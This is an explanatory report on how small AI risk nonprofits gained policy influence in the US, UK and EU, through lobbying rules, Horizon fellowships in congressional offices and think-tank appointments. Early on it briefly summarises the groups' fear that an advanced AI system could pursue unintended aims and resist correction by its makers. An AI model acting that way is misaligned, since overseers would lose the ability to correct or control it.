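# How small AI risk nonprofits gained influence over national AI policy in the US, UK and EU

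## Who the groups are and how their influence can be judged

AI risk nonprofits are groups concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most work from Washington, London, Brussels or the San Francisco Bay Area. Since 2015 they have tried to get governments to test, restrain or at least watch the companies that build the most capable systems. Many of their founders and early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good.

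The groups fear that someone could use an AI system to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or that a system could pursue aims its makers did not intend and be beyond their power to correct. Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, to end in human extinction. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, writes on its *About Us* page, "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us," and wants an international ban on building such systems. Most of the other groups ask for less, typically safety tests, incident reports and published risk plans for frontier models, which are the most capable general models of their time.

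Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics into six factions in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The AI risk nonprofits belong to the one she calls AI Safety. Another faction, the AI Populists, objects mainly to who controls the technology. The two often want the same bill or candidate, and the election-spending tracker that Gage uses counts both as "pro-safety", so a win for that side is not necessarily a win for the nonprofits.

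### From one conference to a field

In January 2015, the newly founded Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico where researchers discussed how to make AI safe and beneficial. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats the conference as a landmark because it produced a research agenda and an open letter that more than 8,000 people eventually signed. The organisations promoting this work were then a handful of research and convening bodies in Oxford, Cambridge, Boston and Berkeley. GovAI, now a research centre on AI governance, began at about the same time. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that GovAI's founding premise, that AI would transform the world within decades, was speculative at the time.

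Rough estimates suggest that the number of people working on AI safety governance, policy and advocacy grew from about 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, across some 45 organisations. The 2025 figure includes the European AI Office, other state bodies and teams inside AI companies, and falls below 400 without them. Both figures are uncertain because they depend on guesses about who counts, but this is not a large lobby by any method of counting.

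The individual organisations are the size of a law practice or a school:

- The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity that does research and builds up the field, had an operating budget of $7.2 million and revenue of $10.2 million in its 2024 filing year, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* profile.
- METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, spent $8.2 million in 2024 and took in $13.6 million, on the tax figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* entry.
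- The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, went from 20 to 28 staff in 2025. LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) forecasts another 50% in 2026, and records 6,089 applications for a research fellowship that had drawn 638 the year before.
- The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports 35 full-time-equivalent staff in CFG's *Annual Report 2025*, though it also works on biotechnology.
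- ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026. About three of them worked on the UK Parliament.

### Legal forms and lobbying limits

An American group's tax status determines what it may do in politics. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from tax, and in return the group may lobby only a little and may not take part in elections, including by donating to candidates or endorsing them. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) points out that many charities avoid politics altogether for fear of the tax authorities.

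US law limits a charity's lobbying in one of two ways. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, a standard vague enough to frighten a cautious board. Since 1976, a charity has been able to choose a numerical cap instead by filing a one-page form. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula for the cap, which is a percentage of the charity's yearly spending on its charitable purposes. The percentage falls as that spending rises. Here is the calculation for a charity that spends $7.2 million a year, the size of the Center for AI Safety.

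| Slice of yearly spending | Rate | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5,700,000 | 5% | $285,000 |
| Total, $7,200,000 | | $510,000 |

The charity may therefore spend about 7% of its money, or $510,000, on lobbying. It may spend up to a quarter of that allowance, $127,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators (Political Law Briefing, 2026). If it spent $600,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $90,000 excess, or $22,500, and it could lose its tax exemption if it repeatedly exceeded the limit over four years. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of total spending, so a very rich charity can spend little more on lobbying than a mid-sized one.

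The cap restricts charities less than it seems to, because it covers only attempts to influence legislation. It does not apply to nonpartisan analysis of a bill, technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, training for people who later take government jobs, or advice to an agency on a rule. The federal disclosure law defines lobbying differently and excludes testimony, formal comments to agencies and grassroots work. Published lobbying totals therefore miss much of what these groups do.

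A group that wants to lobby without limit can set up a 501(c)(4), but its donors get no tax deduction. A 501(c)(4) may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main purpose. It often operates alongside a 501(c)(3). The Center for AI Safety has a sister 501(c)(4), which had two employees at the end of 2023, according to Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc* listing. ControlAI uses a 501(c)(4) for its American work. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs on all sides in the 2026 midterms, ten times the yearly budget of the Center for AI Safety.

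Britain has no numerical formula for how much a charity may campaign, so the regulator, the Charity Commission, judges each case individually. A charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change serves its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or back a party. ControlAI operates in Britain as a nonprofit company limited by guarantee, and charity rules do not apply to such a company unless it also registers as a charity. Near an election, any group that spends above a threshold on campaigns that could sway voters must register with the Electoral Commission. The statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so nonprofits and technology companies that lobby through their own staff do not appear on it.

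In Brussels, the main tool for lobbying disclosure is the Transparency Register, which the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of member governments run jointly. Registered organisations declare their aims, funding and spending on EU lobbying, but the register does not limit how much they spend. Commissioners and the most senior officials are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists.

### Where policy is made

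A bill in Congress has to get through committees and floor votes in two chambers and then be signed by the president, and most bills fail. The president can also act alone by executive order, federal agencies write detailed rules, and fifty state legislatures pass their own laws. A small group gains influence by finding someone in government who already shares its goals. About 40% of the advocates whom Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials, and lobbyists spent most of their effort helping allies and much less trying to convert opponents. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes telecommunications lobbyists who took a proposal for a popular tax cut to a junior congressman in 1999. They would supply the organising and publicity, and he would get a reputation for getting things done. A nonprofit with draft text and a few experts can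 make the same kind of offer to a committee aide or a state senator.

A British government with a majority in the Commons passes most of what it proposes, so ministers, their advisers and officials in the responsible department make the decisions that count. Companies direct their lobbying accordingly. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the science and technology department between late 2024 and late 2025, with nearly nine industry voices for each one from outside industry. ControlAI had none of those meetings. The writer belongs to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, but the counts come from government disclosures. Backbench MPs and members of the House of Lords are far easier to reach than ministers. They can ask questions, secure debates, sit on committees and table amendments, but they usually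 cannot pass anything the government opposes. By May 2026 ControlAI had persuaded 93 of them, plus 32 members of the devolved legislatures, to sign a statement calling for binding regulation.

Only the European Commission can propose EU law. The Parliament and the Council then amend the proposal separately and negotiate a common text, after which the Commission and technical bodies fill in the detail through guidelines, standards and codes of practice. Outside groups can influence each stage. Before proposing a law, the Commission holds consultations and convenes expert groups. Belfield records that 52 experts sat on its group on AI, and that the responsible commissioner indicated the coming regulation would build on their work. In Parliament, a single member, the rapporteur, steers each file and needs a lot of expertise but has only a small staff. In the Council, a national ministry can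 put forward a group's wording. The late technical stage gets the least press attention, and few people there can write a workable definition.

Belfield lists five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, that make it easier for experts without money or votes to persuade governments. Experts do better when (1) the issue is uncertain and salient, (2) they have access to decision-makers and understand them, (3) respected data exist and the experts' goals fit the norms of the institutions they address, (4) they get involved at an early or technical stage, and (5) they are more credible and united than their competitors. Belfield, an insider who worked at one of the Cambridge centres, thought in 2020 that the AI community met most of these conditions, but that its opportunity might shrink as the subject became political. The subject has since become political. In the NBC exit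 poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters in November 2026 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Officials now have more reason to care about AI, but experts have less control over how it is debated.

### Testing a claim of influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done without the group. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so researchers have to infer influence from evidence. The most useful method is to compare the group's proposal with each draft and the final law, noting their dates, to find wording, numbers or definitions that appeared first in the proposal.

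In March 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza reports that Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's input, and that 11 MPs from several parties co-sponsored it. This is clear evidence that ControlAI influenced a proposal, but the Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May, so it does not yet show influence on the law.

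Political scientists distinguish two kinds of evidence for claims of influence. A hoop test is one that a true claim must pass. If a group shaped a clause, for example, it should have held the idea before the clause existed and had some contact with the drafters. Failing the test makes the claim very unlikely, but passing it proves little, since other people may have had the same idea and the same contacts. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as an email in which an official wrote "we have adopted your definition". The absence of such an email means little, because most influence doesn't leave one.

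An example with invented numbers illustrates the asymmetry. An observer starts out 20% confident that a group caused a clause. Early authorship and contact would exist 95% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Finding them raises confidence only to about 28% (0.95 × 0.2, divided by that plus 0.6 × 0.8), while finding that they are missing lowers it to 3%. The email would turn up 30% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false. Finding it raises confidence from 20% to 79%, while not finding it lowers confidence only to 15%.

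Most of what nonprofits publish about themselves is hoop-test evidence, which can keep a claim of influence plausible but can't confirm it. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that roughly half the UK lawmakers the group briefed went on to support its campaign and that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. That is a remarkable recruitment rate for a team of its size. But signing commits a politician to little, and campaigns differ in what they achieve with the signatures they collect. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign, one of lgonza's comparisons, collected the names of 412 MPs from 2005, and a Climate Change Act followed in 2008. Even in that case, it is hard to tell how much credit Friends of the Earth deserves, because around a hundred other organisations had joined the coalition.

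The most common problem with claims of influence is that several groups share the credit. If three nonprofits, two academics and a minister all wanted a safety institute, removing any one of them might have changed nothing. It is easier to credit a group with a policy's timing or details than with its existence, because the government might have acted anyway, but later or with a different threshold. A group can also have influence that it regrets. Readers of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026), ControlAI's case for a much larger budget, objected that early warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI might be could decide to race to build it.

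### Money and outcomes in Washington

Accounts of successful lobbying are a biased sample, because people rarely write about the campaigns that failed. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner and colleagues drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked each lobbyist to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to the reimbursement of social workers in nursing homes. The team conducted more than 300 interviews, grouped the advocates into 214 "sides" that each shared a goal, and followed every issue for about four years.

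Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. By then it had changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* found that money predicted very little of who succeeded in lobbying. Across individual organisations, no correlation between a resource (lobbying budget, campaign donations, members, former officials on the payroll) and success reached 0.10. On issues where one side had more of a given resource, that side won between 45% and 56% of the time. According to the publisher's synopsis, resources explain under 5% of the difference between success and failure. The book's explanation is that a rich side provokes rich opposition, and that rich and poor groups often fight on the same side and so share the same result. Citizens' groups spent about $178,000 each on lobbying, against more than $1 million for the average business.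 Yet on 16 issues where business faced a coalition of citizens' groups with unions or professional associations, business won nine and lost seven.

Money can help groups change policy. In a comparison of each side with its opponents, a large resource advantage (from the 20th to the 80th percentile) raised a challenger's predicted chance of changing policy within two years from 17% to 32%. The effect had disappeared after four years. The executive branch mattered more. Challengers had a 24% chance when the administration was not defending existing policy and 6% when it was.

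The study has limits. Existing policy already reflects wealthy interests' earlier victories, as the study acknowledges, and some issues are never lobbied on because nobody can pay to raise them. The Cato Institute review makes the related point that money secures a chance to compete even if it does not decide the result. Yackee (2010) admired the book but wanted to know more about what does determine policy change. The sample also leans towards Congress, undercounts fights inside agencies and courts, and predates super PACs.

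The findings are mixed for small nonprofits. Lack of money is not a great handicap if a group has allies inside government and reputable supporters. But groups that want new rules must change the status quo, and such efforts usually fail. Their odds improve when they defend existing laws, as when they resist pre-emption, a federal measure that would override state AI laws.

The findings also bear on ControlAI's request for money. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* puts the chance of an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% on that budget and about 30% on something like $500 million, partly because almost nobody wants to die and so no strong interest group stands in the way. One reader asked what forecasting record supported such figures, and the post gives little information about this. The tax cut that the telecommunications lobbyists took to their junior congressman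 shows that a proposal can fail even without organised opposition. Leech and colleagues found that nearly 100 groups supported it, none organised against it and only two House members voted against it. But the Senate put it off, the president vetoed a bill to which supporters had attached it, on other grounds, and the budget surplus that had made it affordable vanished. Opponents of AI regulation, meanwhile, now have super PACs.

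### What makes a policy last

A policy counts as durable here if, after two years or a change of government, it or a successor measure is still in force and has legal authority, a budget or staff. A change of government is the harder test, because a two-year-old programme under the ministers who created it has not yet had to survive opposition from those in power.

Executive action is the quickest kind of policy change to obtain and the easiest to lose. In 1997 a lawyer at the US Interior Department, with President Clinton's approval, issued an opinion that restricted waste sites at mines. Industry went to Congress and got an exemption for a single mine. After 2001 President Bush's appointees withdrew the opinion. Baumgartner and colleagues followed this dispute as one of their 98 issues. Executive measures do sometimes survive a change of president. The Bush administration kept a Clinton-era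 rule that cut sulphur in petrol and extended it to diesel. Car makers and environmentalists both wanted the rule, and the evidence was hard to dispute.

Once passed, a statute tends to stay in force. A bill to repeal an American law needs the same approval from committees, both chambers and the president as the original did, and it usually fails for the same reasons other bills do. A British statute is less protected, since a new majority can repeal it within a session. An EU regulation is the most protected, because only the Commission can propose a change and Parliament and the Council must both agree to it, although they can also agree to postpone the difficult provisions.

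Government funding ends unless someone renews it. When campaigners for newborn hearing tests won federal funds in 1999, states received 22 grants of roughly $150,000 each, and the campaigners immediately started work on the next round. An institution is more durable because it has expert staff, contracts under way and officials who will argue for its survival. Governments that dislike an inherited body often find it easier to rename it and give it a new task than to close it. The American AI safety institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Judging the nonprofits' influence then depends on whether the work they wanted continues under the new name, and whether it is protected by statute or only by a minister's goodwill.

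## Fellows placed in government offices

Hardly anyone in Congress works only on AI. In October 2026, Irwin could find no House member who directly employed someone to do so (*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…*, 2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican with a bill on reporting AI incidents, was about to recruit the first. In other offices, an aide handles AI alongside several other subjects and relies on committee staff for technical advice.

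A nonprofit can fill this gap by paying an expert's salary and lending the expert to the office. In *Internships in Congressional Offices*, the Congressional Research Service calls these experts fellows and says a sponsoring employer or association often pays them. The practice is common, and the programmes in the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) include one for environmental graduate students and one for mid-career health experts.

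The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, is the main supplier of AI fellows. It trains people with expertise in AI and biotechnology and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. It grew out of a 2022 project of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon takes no policy positions, so people disagree about whether it is an AI risk nonprofit, though its first funder is concerned about catastrophic risk.

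### How a placement works

Horizon recruits once a year. Its call for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026, and it planned to make most offers by the end of November, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but need no policy experience. Horizon advertises through universities and on the effective altruism movement's jobs board, which listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under AI safety and biosecurity. It has also advertised on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, in *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. Advertising in these places could tilt the applicant pool towards people already worried about AI, even if Horizon never asks applicants what they believe.

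New fellows train part-time and online for about ten weeks from January to March. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in policy. In April and May they look for a host. They choose which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Opportunity Desk (2025) gave Horizon's placement rate as 100%, and the 2026 call puts it at "nearly 100%". Some fellows take two posts, one after the other. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* reported that one biosecurity graduate was to start at a think tank and then move to the executive branch.

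Horizon pays the salary throughout, and its rates have risen.

| | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | none |
| 2026 cohort | $75,000 | $113,000 | none |
| 2027 cohort | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |

Horizon pays up to $153,000 in the first year for a mid-level fellow in the 2027 cohort, including allowances for benefits, professional development and relocation, and the host pays no salary. Thirty-five fellows at that rate would cost about $5.4 million.

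The 2023 figures come from an interview with Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Zwetsloot said Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. In July 2026 Horizon opened a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which seems to relax this principle. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes how it sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. It pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows start at $250,000, which is above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. The programme is meant to fill urgent vacancies rather than start careers, as the regular fellowship tries to do.

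The host office directs a fellow's work once the placement begins. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its website to expect "drafting legislation" and educating members and colleagues, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). A recent graduate bound for Congress as an AI policy fellow told Washington and Lee University that the work would include pitching members on ideas for bills, letters and hearings. The work can be practical in the executive branch, where one member of Horizon's first cohort helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

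Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place 35 more in 2026, according to its early 2026 job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. It reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure is weak evidence that Horizon changed their careers, because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want a policy career and some would have found one anyway. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors written when Horizon had placed about 50 people, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The fellows it interviewed said that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

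### TechCongress and the AAAS

Horizon's defenders point out that others placed fellows in government first. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 and also places them in federal agencies. Professional societies run parallel programmes and often share AAAS's orientation sessions. IEEE-USA's *General Information*, for example, describes a programme that offers electrical engineers a $95,000 stipend and a $5,000 relocation allowance. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, is closer to Horizon in subject. It sends 10 to 12 fellows for 10 to 12 months, according to a list from the House Democratic Caucus. Its senior fellows have at least eight years' experience, according to its *How to host a fellow*.

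Horizon has more fellows than TechCongress, places them in think tanks and agencies as well as Congress, and focuses on the two technologies that most worried its first funder. It has also granted $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* profile.

### Free labour as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, offers an explanation of lobbying that fits fellows well. Hall and Deardorff asked why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be wasteful if lobbying worked by changing minds or buying votes. They argued that legislators have too little time to pursue all their goals, since progress on any issue takes staff work, information and political intelligence. A lobbyist who supplies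 these things free, for one issue only, doesn't change an ally's views but lets the ally's office do more on that issue without doing less on others.

Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week for technology policy and spends 10 on AI and 30 on broadband. A free fellow adds 40 hours that the office can use only for AI. If the other staff carry on as before, AI work rises from 10 hours to 50. If the office moves its own 10 hours to broadband, AI still gets 40, and broadband also rises to 40. Some of the gift leaks into another subject, but AI work at least quadruples. (The numbers are invented, but the logic is Hall and Deardorff's.)

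On this theory, a fellow should make the most difference in an office that is keen on AI and short of staff, and very little in one that is indifferent or hostile. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that lobbyists put most of their effort into helping allies. If the theory is right, staff can truthfully say that the senator makes all the decisions even when the fellow's sponsor has changed what the office gets done.

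Horizon differs from the theory in one respect, which is that Hall and Deardorff's lobbyist chooses which legislator to help and on what, whereas Horizon's fellows choose their own hosts and the hosts set the work. Horizon therefore subsidises attention to AI more than any particular position on it, and a fellow in an office that wants lighter regulation would help to draft it.

### The 2023 investigation

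In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working for senators closely involved in AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his AI plans, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing with Josh Hawley to require licences for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs of the closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows attending.

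Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that was nominally independent of the pro-Israel lobby and paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

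Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the grantmaker had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were Open Philanthropy consultants. He denied that Open Philanthropy or its grantees were out to make money.

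Heinrich's office said the senator decided policy and senior aides supervised his fellow. Young's fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", according to the senator's spokesperson, and worked mainly on biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chipmaking and research, and that it had since hired the fellow full-time. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

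Of Stretton's two charges, the one about industry is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. But Open Philanthropy received no shares for its grant, and Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. The charge about policy interests is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy wanted government to take catastrophic risk seriously, and it paid for people who would advise government on AI. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, it said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the document does not contradict Zwetsloot outright, but it does show that the funder wanted the programme to do more than fill vacancies.

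Two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* raised similar concerns about export controls on advanced chips. Horizon wrote in its profiles that a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", and that another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

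The Examiner also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a Horizon board member.

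### What the law allows

Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government, and the Examiner repeated the claim. The statute supports the claim only for agencies. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title lets certain outside organisations assign an employee to a "Federal agency". That term covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. The definition does not mention House or Senate offices, and a senator's personal office bears little resemblance to the bodies listed.

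A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or related services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An assignment can last two years, and the agency head may extend it by up to two more.

Each chamber of Congress has its own rules for fellows. The House Ethics Committee allows outside fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and "do not give undue advantage to special interest groups". The Senate has a similar educational test, and the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) lets the supervising senator decide whether a programme passes. This is a weak check, because the senator gets a free member of staff. The test is also in some tension with Horizon's argument that government needs fellows because it is short of experts. The Rapid Response fellows, whom Horizon expects to be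 useful from the first day, go only to the executive branch, where the congressional test does not apply.

Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* also requires anyone who works full-time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year without being on a government payroll to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. For anyone with outside pay who serves longer than four weeks, the supervisor must report the source and amount of that pay at the start of the service, at the end of each quarter and on departure.

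None of this prevents what Stretton objected to. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest*, the Senate's conflict rule forbids staff to advance legislation whose main purpose is to serve their own or their family's financial interests, or those of a small class to which they belong. It does not cover a sponsor's policy aims. The House's "undue advantage" wording comes closer to covering his complaint, but it is vague. Each chamber would have to change its own rules to ban fellows from working on their funders' issues, because amending the 1970 act would not achieve this.

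Senate offices partly meet Skaggs's request for disclosure by filing the pay reports with the Office of Public Records. But reports that name Horizon leave out its donors. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that in 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts, and the filings identify the fund but not the donor. Horizon says it refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policies, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the donors are.

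The rules on personal financial disclosure also have a gap. In 2021, a Senate fellow had to file a report only if paid at least $132,552. Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, so a fellow on that salary who owned shares in the AI company they came from would not have had to declare them on that form.

Before the controversy began, TechCongress founder Travis Moore asked for a wider register of fellows and staff on loan, which would be public and regularly updated (Moore, 2021, *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*). He wanted to help offices find expertise, but the register would also help anyone trying to trace influence. Neither chamber appears to have tightened its rules on fellows since the Politico investigation.

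### Brussels and London

The nearest European counterpart to Horizon is the Talos Fellowship. It began in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, run by Training for Good, a charity with roots in effective altruism. Fellows study AI policy online and train in Brussels. Some then take a paid placement of four to six months, usually at a think tank. Others get help applying for policy jobs or the European Commission's five-month traineeship.

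Talos cannot easily copy the American model, because EU institutions accept free staff from a narrower range of employers. The Commission borrows staff, called seconded national experts, normally for up to four years. Their employer, usually a public administration in a member state, keeps paying them. Members of the European Parliament pay their accredited assistants from the Parliament's budget. A Brussels nonprofit can therefore prepare candidates for official jobs, but the institution usually has to hire and pay them. This gives the nonprofit less control over timing, but nobody can accuse it of paying the staff who draft the law.

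Research councils and learned societies fund doctoral students to spend about three months at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in Westminster. The students serve Parliament as a whole, writing briefings for MPs and peers. An MP who takes a researcher paid by an outside group must register the help as a donation if its value passes a threshold, and the public register names the donor. Government departments also take secondees, but direct recruitment into a new state body has been the more important British route for AI.

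### Looking for a fellow's work in the law

No public record traces a provision of an American AI law to a Horizon fellow. The closest cases are Blumenthal's licensing plan and Banks's chip bill, the GAIN AI Act. In both, a fellow with relevant knowledge was in the office at about the right time, which passes a hoop test for influence but does not confirm it. Neither proposal became law, which limits their value as evidence. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final bill in December 2025.

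Fellows in other fields have a somewhat better record. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* credits two of its fellows, one of whom served in 2020, with work on the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law that Congress passed in June 2024. It notes that bills often take years, so several fellows may work on one in turn. Horizon's first cohort had barely four years to influence legislation by the end of 2026. However, the society is describing its own programme, and working on an act is much less than being responsible for a clause in it.

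The lack of evidence about Horizon should only slightly reduce confidence in its influence, because congressional staff write in their member's name and the public has no right to their offices' internal papers. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. Agencies are a better place to look because the act covers them, although officials can withhold many internal discussions. But Congress has also passed very little AI law in which a fellow's wording could appear, and secrecy does not explain that, since statutes are public.

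Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he expected many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", and that government needed permanent experts because fellowships were too small to meet the demand. The most likely lasting result is former fellows in permanent posts, though those on committee staffs depend on the majority party, which hires most of the staff. Four years after Horizon's first cohort, Moran's was still the only House office Irwin could find that was recruiting its own full-time AI specialist.

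## Think-tank research and government appointments

Fellows mostly enter government as junior or mid-level staff, but a think tank can supply people for senior posts. A donor pays for a research team, which spends a few years becoming the recognised authority on a narrow question. A new president then appoints some of its members, and they turn their research into a rule. American think tanks have long worked this way, because each president fills thousands of posts and many appointees spend their years out of office at research institutes. The two best-documented AI cases are the controls on chip exports to China and President Biden's 2023 executive order.

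### CSET and the argument about chips

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The grant averaged about $11 million a year, roughly 50% more than the Center for AI Safety spends annually. Two more grants in 2021 added $47 million. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

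Open Philanthropy expected governments to act on AI increasingly often and wanted them to be well advised. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists as one of CSET's goals to "train and prepare staff, students, faculty, and affiliates for key roles" in policy, so government appointments were part of the plan from the start. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on harmful regulation, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in early 2021, and the larger of the two new grants followed that August.

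CSET, a national security think tank, has told Politico that it has full discretion over its research and recommendations. Its most consequential work was on computer chips. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China, which was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories, would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced ones without specialised equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Without that equipment, China would have to keep buying the best chips from firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Democracies could then refuse to sell those chips for particular uses, such as weapons and surveillance, or to particular users. In January 2021, a CSET brief by Khan identified further "chokepoints" in China's supply, including materials and chip design software.

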